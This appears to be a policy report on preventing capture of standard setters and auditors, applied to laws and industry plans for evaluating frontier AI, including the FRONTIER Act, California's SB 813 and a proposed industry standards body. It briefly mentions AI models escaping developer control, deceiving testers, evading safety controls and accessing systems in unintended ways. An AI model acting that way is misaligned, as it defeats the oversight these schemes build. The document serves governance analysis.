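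A monitoring board cannot prevent every threat, but a legislature can make threats less useful by requiring politicians to override a standard openly. In 2008 the Commission got much of what it wanted under the IASB's name by pressing the IASB to act, and so avoided having to defend legislation of its own. A minimum consultation period that trustees could not waive would have given investors time to object, though it would have made a European exception more likely.

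### Who sits on the board

After the first fight over stock options, the companies that prepare accounts tried to gain more influence over FASB's trustees. In 1996 the Financial Executives Institute, which represented company finance chiefs, proposed changes that the SEC believed would put these companies in control. Levitt, who had advised FASB to retreat on options two years earlier, now protected it by threatening to withdraw the SEC's recognition unless most trustees represented the public interest. The SEC Historical Society says the new board of trustees had such a majority, with company representatives limited to a quarter of the seats.

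The backgrounds of the people who write standards may matter as much. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, compared 149 draft standards that FASB proposed between 1973 and 2007 with the careers and politics of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in those years.

Allen and Ramanna judged the draft accounting standards using 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms, recording whether the auditors thought each draft would make accounts more relevant to investors' decisions and more reliable. Drafts from boards with more members from investment banking and investment management tended to score higher on relevance and lower on reliability. This was partly because these boards were more likely to propose fair value, which bases accounts on current prices or estimates of them. Careers in auditing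 showed no clear effect. Boards with more Democrats appeared to favour reliability, but that result disappeared once Allen and Ramanna accounted for careers in finance.

The audit firms had their own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits over uncertain estimates, so Allen and Ramanna also had two experienced research assistants judge the drafts. They repeated their analysis leaving out one standard setter at a time, and the main results held. But they could not tell whether members from finance acted on their own beliefs or whether the industry had secured their appointment. Finance was growing in those years, which could explain both the appointments and the new standards.

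Interests within the industry also differ. An investment manager may want current prices in a bank's accounts, while the bank may want to keep them out during a crisis. A limit on finance professionals would therefore be a crude safeguard if it treated both as one interest. FASB's full-time posts offer more protection because members no longer work for a company that a standard affects.

### Checkers that compete for clients

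A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. American regulators used ratings in many of their rules. For example, some funds could buy only bonds with high ratings, and insurers had to hold more capital against bonds with low ones. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise particular agencies whose ratings would count under its rules. A high rating then had legal value to a borrower, even if investors doubted its accuracy.

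By then the companies that issued bonds were starting to pay for the ratings. A borrower wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper, and an agency that refuses to give one may lose the work. The problem was worst with mortgage securities, which banks made by combining thousands of home loans and selling the right to the repayments. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a planned security, then hire the one that demanded the fewest protections for investors. In October 2007 Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, warned its directors that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", according to Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*.

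The agencies gave their highest rating to huge numbers of these securities, then downgraded many of them in 2007 and 2008 as borrowers failed to pay. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models and the unexpected fall in house prices also contributed to the failure, so competition for clients was not the only cause.

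Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested how competition affected the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated this market, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries to see how the two older agencies' ratings changed.

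Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond prices less closely. Standard & Poor's also became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

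Becker and Milbourn found it unlikely that Fitch had grown fastest where defaults were already hard to predict, because other financial measures predicted defaults just as well in those industries. They also got similar results when they predicted Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995. The study cannot rule out every other cause, and it does not cover the mortgage securities that failed in the crisis. But it contradicts the common assumption that adding another checker will improve quality. A possible explanation is that competition reduces an agency's future profits, so the agency has less to lose by damaging its reputation.

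The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and use other measures of credit risk. The SEC took until 2023 to replace the ratings in one of its trading rules. The Act reduced the official demand for high ratings without changing who pays for them. Congress also asked the SEC to consider a system that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the SEC never adopted one.

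### An experiment with pollution auditors

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that kind of reform on factories. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules did not work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements properly.

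Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and randomly chose the others for a new one with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees;
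- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements;
- in the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing better auditors.

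About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically varied). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator punished severe violations more heavily, so these factories had the strongest reason to change once reports were honest.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They think the changes depended on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat measurements an assigned auditor could take a bribe. Extra pay in the second year seemed to improve accuracy further, but the researchers did not assign it at random.

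### When safeguards conflict

| Route to capture | Main safeguard | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A compulsory levy with many payers | Weak: donors sought influence, but the link to particular standards is unproven |
| Staffing | Full-time members, and limits on each interest's share of seats | Moderate that careers influence standards, weak that any safeguard works |
| Control of information | Conflict-of-interest rules and independent checks | Strong for repeat measurements as part of the Gujarat package, otherwise mainly court cases |
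| Political threats | Secure funding, fixed consultation periods and open procedures for overruling a standard | Strong that threats work, weak that these safeguards stop them |
| Competition among checkers for clients | Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements | Strong for the whole package in Gujarat, but untested in most other fields |
| Using a standard against rivals | Antitrust lawsuits | Strong that the abuse occurred, uncertain how well lawsuits deter it |

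A standard setter that excludes industry members can lose expertise. The people who knew most about boiler controls worked for companies that made or inspected them, so ASME would have lost much of its knowledge if it had banned them. It could have kept James on the subcommittee but excluded him from questions about his employer's rivals. Excluding individual members in this way does not help when a rule affects every company in an industry. The standard setter may then need engineers from industry to explain the options and people without a financial interest to choose between them.

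Open membership brings in more knowledge, but it also let the steel companies pack the NFPA's meeting. Voting rules can prevent this by restricting the vote to people who joined well before the meeting, or by giving each interest group a fixed share of the vote. These rules can also delay newcomers who have useful objections.

Random assignment also has a drawback. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl compares rating agencies with a plan for government-licensed companies to check AI systems. He argues that AI developers would favour the fastest and cheapest checker, but that assigning checkers at random would remove the competition meant to encourage better tests. Bonuses like those in Gujarat might partly solve this, because auditors could earn more by being accurate even if they could not compete for clients.

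Paying for accuracy requires a reliable way to measure it. In Gujarat, engineers could usually repeat a pollution reading within a couple of weeks, but it can take years to find out whether a credit rating was right. A checker that misjudges the risk of a rare disaster may collect bonuses for a long time before anyone discovers the mistake.

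## What have legislatures decided about who may evaluate frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluating a model means testing what it can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. American legislators have so far decided more about who should evaluate these models than about how to do it. They mainly rely on the independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. California passed a law on IVOs in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would require the largest AI developers to hire them.

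### A market for regulators

The theory behind IVOs comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argued that legislators and officials lack the specialised knowledge to regulate AI well, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They proposed that governments set the desired outcomes and require AI companies to buy regulation from private regulators. Governments would license these regulators, which would compete to find better ways of reaching the outcomes.

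Suppose a legislature decided that no AI model should give a novice useful help in making a nerve agent. It could let private regulators choose the test. One might have chemists question the model, and another might watch novices use it on a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. The government would compare the results and could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients' models proved dangerous.

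Under this plan, the same private body writes the detailed rules and checks whether companies follow them, and each company chooses which body to use. A listed company cannot choose who sets its accounting standards, and a power company cannot switch to more lenient rules for the electricity grid.

Fathom, an American non-profit, developed the IVO model from these ideas and sponsored California's bill. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom told senators that IVOs resembled successful arrangements such as FASB, the accounting standard setter. The comparison is weak because FASB does not check companies' accounts and has no competitors or clients to please. An IVO that a developer hires is more like an audit firm or a credit rating agency.

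### How California's bill lost its liability shield

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, SB 813, in February 2025. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that it changed considerably between versions. As the bill stood in 2025, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act on their own. A designated organization would have certified AI models that met its requirements and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting them.

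Certification was voluntary, but the bill offered developers a large reward for it. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A hospital patient hurt in a cyberattack, for example, would have had to show that the developer was careless even though a state-approved body had certified the model. The Colorado judge in Telecky thought a similar presumption about power lines was almost impossible to rebut.

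The January 2026 version of the bill dropped the presumption. It renamed the private bodies IVOs and gave a new state commission the power to designate them, but IVOs would still have set their own requirements and issued certificates. The bill's opponents then included the California Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives. The complaint was fair, because the certificate was voluntary and no longer protected anyone in court.

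The bill changed again in June, so that the commission itself would have written the standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission with seats for AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the accounting profession and the Attorney General. The commission would have published two kinds of standard, one for minimum compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. IVOs would have specialised in the safety standards.

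The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field to write sound standards for all of them. It also pointed out that the bill did not settle whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public notice, comment and court review. In August legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standard. The Assembly passed what remained by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026.

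### What the California Act provides

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs, develop an application process and decide when to suspend or end a designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

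Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider existing standards from governments, standards organisations, auditors and AI companies, and set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Act does not require the agency to write a test for any particular danger or to name a private body to write one.

No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. IVOs no longer certify models, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

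The one remaining legal benefit applies when someone sues over harm from an AI system. The fact that an audit followed a standard "identified under this chapter" is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Recognition as evidence of care is the weakest of the seven legal forms, and a judge might well have admitted such an audit without the Act. The wording is close to New Mexico's instruction to juries about industry codes.

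The benefit also depends on the standard the auditor followed rather than on who the auditor was, so a developer could apparently claim it after hiring a firm that the state had never designated as an IVO. It is unclear which standards count. The June version would have had the commission publish standards for audits, but the Act only requires the agency to identify existing ones while it develops its criteria for IVOs. If the agency does not list them clearly, a court may have to decide. The clause could also help an injured person, who could use it to show the jury an audit whose warnings the company had ignored.

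### Audits without auditors, and auditors without audits

A second California bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day. It concerns the registration of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* analysed an earlier version, which covered only audits that a state statute required from an independent auditor. In July 2026 the committee could not identify any California statute that required such an audit for an AI system.

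California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the developer decides how far to follow them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required an outside auditor to report each year on whether developers followed their frameworks. Legislators removed that requirement, as well as similar ones in bills on health care and companion chatbots.

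In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. The committee similarly concluded that the main obstacle was uncertainty over who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent and competent. SB 813 and AB 1405 try to create a supply of recognised auditors before any law requires audits, but firms have little reason to train auditors without such a requirement.

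Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like California's SB 53, it requires them to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, but it also requires them to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, where the developer fell short and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary of the report. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

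According to the California committee, auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, generally accepted auditing standards are an established set of rules on how to plan an audit, gather evidence and stay independent. Those rules could help an auditor check whether a developer held the safety meetings it promised, but they do not explain how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The phrase could instead mean whatever practices AI auditors come to accept. It would then work like a moving reference to a document that has yet to be written, by an organisation that Illinois has not named.

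The Illinois audit also measures the developer only against the Act and the developer's own framework, so a company that carefully followed its own unambitious plan could receive a good report.

TechNet warned that other states were developing their own versions, including a proposal for independent verification organisations in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, while Virginia has passed a law to study the question. Developers might then face several conflicting sets of "best practices". This is still a prediction, because none of these states has issued a technical standard for frontier models.

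### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's plan. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released draft AI legislation. They later split it into separate bills so that different committees could consider them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

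The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bill with three levels of duty. The bill covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A "large" developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire an IVO.

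The public standard is in the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers should achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

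- by helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

This standard leaves the hardest judgement to the IVO. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. On a simple calculation, the expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. A second IVO that puts the chance at 3 per cent would calculate an expected harm of $150 billion and fail the model. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to settle which IVO is right, and the two might also disagree about the benefits.

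The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, metrics and methods, how it will keep them up to date and who will carry them out. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The licence is therefore a kind of official endorsement of the IVO's methods. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for all assessments, and would have 180 days to write the first rules.

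The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proves misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if the models the IVO verified fail to meet the public standard, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

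The June draft would have had IVOs check whether developers complied with the law and judge whether their precautions were adequate. The July bill separates these jobs. Every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. This auditor needs no licence, but a licensed IVO then judges whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are adequate.

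| Measure | Who writes the test | Who checks | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, 2025 draft | Each private body, in a plan the Attorney General accepts | The same private body, if the developer wants a certificate | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Each IVO proposes its methods, and the agency identifies existing standards | An auditor, if the developer wants one | The audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
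| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody in particular, since the Act refers to generally accepted standards | An outside auditor, every year | A compulsory report on compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer writes its framework, within federal minimum requirements | An unlicensed outside auditor, every year | A compulsory report on compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Congress sets the outcome, and each IVO proposes its methods | A licensed IVO, at least every six months | A compulsory report on adequacy, which may lead to an emergency order |

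### What follows a bad assessment

The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. These assessments cover models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

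IVOs cannot fine a developer or block a model. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day. Because officials make these decisions, the bill avoids most of the constitutional problems that the private horse racing regulator faced.

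The bill provides little enforcement between a poor report and an emergency. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for very large developers that fail to hire an IVO, refuse it access or do not respond to its reports, but it lists no fine for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill part of the gap, but that phrase appears among the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so it may not apply to developers. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government press companies to fix weaknesses early, instead of waiting until a catastrophe is close.

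The duty to hire an IVO might also start late, because it takes effect a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on a client. If the new office is slow to write its rules, or no applicant qualifies, the largest developers will not yet have to hire an IVO, though they would still need the yearly compliance audit.

### Who pays the evaluators?

In each of these schemes, the developer hires its own evaluator. California allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The IVO must report every year on changes in its governance and funding that bear on its independence. In Illinois, the auditor's report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it and how the firm manages them.

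The FRONTIER Act has similar rules for the yearly compliance audit. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The bill demands more independence from IVOs, which must be independent of the whole AI industry and not only of their clients. They must also report their sources of funding and revenue. A senior official at the IVO signs each report to certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. The bill does not itself ban IVO fees that depend on the findings, and it leaves other restrictions on those fees to the Under Secretary.

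Such a ban would prevent only the crudest kind of pressure. A developer that dislikes a report could still pay the full fee and give the next contract to someone else, as bond issuers could with rating agencies. The pressure could be greater here because so few companies are large enough to need an IVO. If an IVO had four clients paying equal fees, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income. It is also hard to see how an organisation that depends on AI developers for nearly all its revenue could be independent of the AI industry, as the bill requires.

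Some evaluators have avoided taking developers' money. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies, although it has used free computing credits. Free credits and early access to models can also make an evaluator dependent on a developer, which can withdraw both. A disclosure rule limited to fees would not cover either.

The California committee describes a June 2026 policy framework in which Anthropic suggested other sources of funding for evaluators. Governments could fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool of money, so that no evaluator relied on one developer. A pool would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat experiment and the compulsory fee that pays for FASB. Neither California's Act nor the FRONTIER Act creates such a pool. The federal bill charges large developers a registration fee, but only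 to cover the cost of registering them.

### Would verifiers race to please developers?

Keller Scholl's comparison with rating agencies suggests that developers would choose the fastest and cheapest checker, but Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and chief executive, thinks competition will improve verification. He argues that detailed rules would soon be outdated because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He instead proposes competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, supports the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons, including the verifiers' specialist expertise and their incentive to compete.

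Scholl describes what developers want from a checker, while Freedman describes what the government wants. Competition will raise quality only if the government's power over licences matters more to an IVO than winning its next contract with a developer.

California's Act does little to make that happen. The agency must consider suspending an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or conduct that casts doubt on its competence, but harm later caused by systems it assessed is not on the list. Freedman's accountability for outcomes is therefore missing, unless the agency adds it or treats a serious misjudgement as incompetence. A lenient report is of little use in California, though, because it brings no certificate and no presumption in court. The 2025 draft would have given developers a much stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor.

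The FRONTIER Act holds IVOs accountable for outcomes. An IVO can lose its licence for wrongly approving a model, but not if it reported the weakness and proposed an adequate remedy, so it has a strong reason to record every serious doubt. Because the Under Secretary and the developer receive reports at the same time, the developer also has less chance to negotiate the wording first. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but each check is discretionary, whereas Gujarat's engineers repeated a fixed share of the measurements.

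Scholl's objection still applies to the federal bill. The developer chooses its IVO, and the section on verification doesn't limit how often it can switch. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless IVO could also keep a clean record for years. The threat to revoke its licence would then work only if officials could discover a bad assessment before a disaster exposed it, which would require testing expertise of their own. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed, because clients would have few alternatives. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

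A licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by "clear and convincing evidence". If an approved model did $2 billion of damage to a power grid without hurting anyone, the IVO might lose its licence but would owe the grid's owners nothing. Courts have given FINRA immunity because it does the SEC's work. That reason applies less well to IVOs, which would compete to sell assessments to the companies they assess, although few firms might accept the risk without some protection.

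### A bill that has to start again

The FRONTIER Act could also undo part of what the states have done. The July version would bar them from imposing new duties on developers over frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws this provision targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin. California's SB 813 would probably survive, because it places no duties on developers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* opposes overriding state safeguards and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

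In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The November 3 elections then gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. After the elections, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

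Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If Illinois's rules were stricter than the federal ones on some point, developers would have to satisfy both.

If Congress does not pass this bill before its two-year term ends in early January, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. House Democrats have not decided who would handle it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own powers. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to help write AI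 bills. Democrats will have enough House votes to pass a bill without Republicans, but not the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

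## What kind of standards body have the AI companies proposed?

While Congress considered a market of competing verifiers, three of the largest AI developers were planning a single body to set standards for frontier models, based on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. With only one body, a developer could not shop around for a lenient verifier, but whoever controlled that body would have great power over the industry. The first version of the plan included government oversight, but the version the companies are reportedly building does not.

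### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested in an essay published on July 14, 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and adapt. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract leading researchers and pay for large amounts of computing. Hassabis does not say who would appoint the board or whether the independent members would have a majority.

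The body would use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to decide which models count as frontier models. The FRONTIER Act and the European AI Act instead use the amount of computing that went into training. Benchmarks are more relevant because they measure what a model can do. But the body would choose the benchmarks and update them regularly, so it could widen or narrow its own jurisdiction. FINRA cannot do that, because Congress decided which firms must join.

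Tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, testers could also look for deception and attempts to get around safety controls. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. The body would at first consult the AI companies on the tests, but Hassabis wants it eventually to write its own and keep them secret, so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

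Developers would begin by voluntarily sharing models with the body "up to 30 days before release". The essay sets no minimum review period. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. This would apply to models from any country, including those published for download. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

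Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. He also does not mention a statute, although a private body could not keep a product off the American market without one. He describes no way for a developer to appeal if its model fails.

### How the government's part stalled

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. This account comes from *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

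The White House had been wary of going so far. In June, an executive order had created a voluntary system for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

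The FINRA-style plan stalled too, and accounts differ on why. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (in Chinese), blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. These explanations could both be true, since the two men's opposition may be why the draft lacked support. Both accounts retell one news story with unnamed sources, so neither confirms the other. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

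OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Most of what is known about the body comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24. It reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December, no reliable report had confirmed a launch.

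李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

These standards could gain legal force even if no statute mentioned SAFA. Illinois will require AI auditors to follow "best practices". If auditors came to accept these standards, a court or regulator might treat them as those best practices, even though no official had approved them.

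The working group has reportedly discussed several people for the leading posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese account, says the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. But the working group had not contacted everyone on its list, and some of these people may no longer be under consideration.

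Two AI researchers were possible scientific advisers, and both could face conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Beth Barnes founded and leads METR, a non-profit evaluator whose staff might need the auditing qualifications that SAFA would set.

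The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. The membership rules were also undecided, and Stan notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. One person who had worked with it doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies just to respond to public concern.

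### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets it as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

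The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord, which asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed.

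These layers settle who should check a company's controls but not how good the controls must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's alarm works without checking whether it goes off soon enough. The signatories promised to meet to "establish standards and best practices", much the same job as the one planned for SAFA. They also accepted that turning the four steps into law might make sense as the technology develops.

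A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's statement on what the companies will do:

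| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

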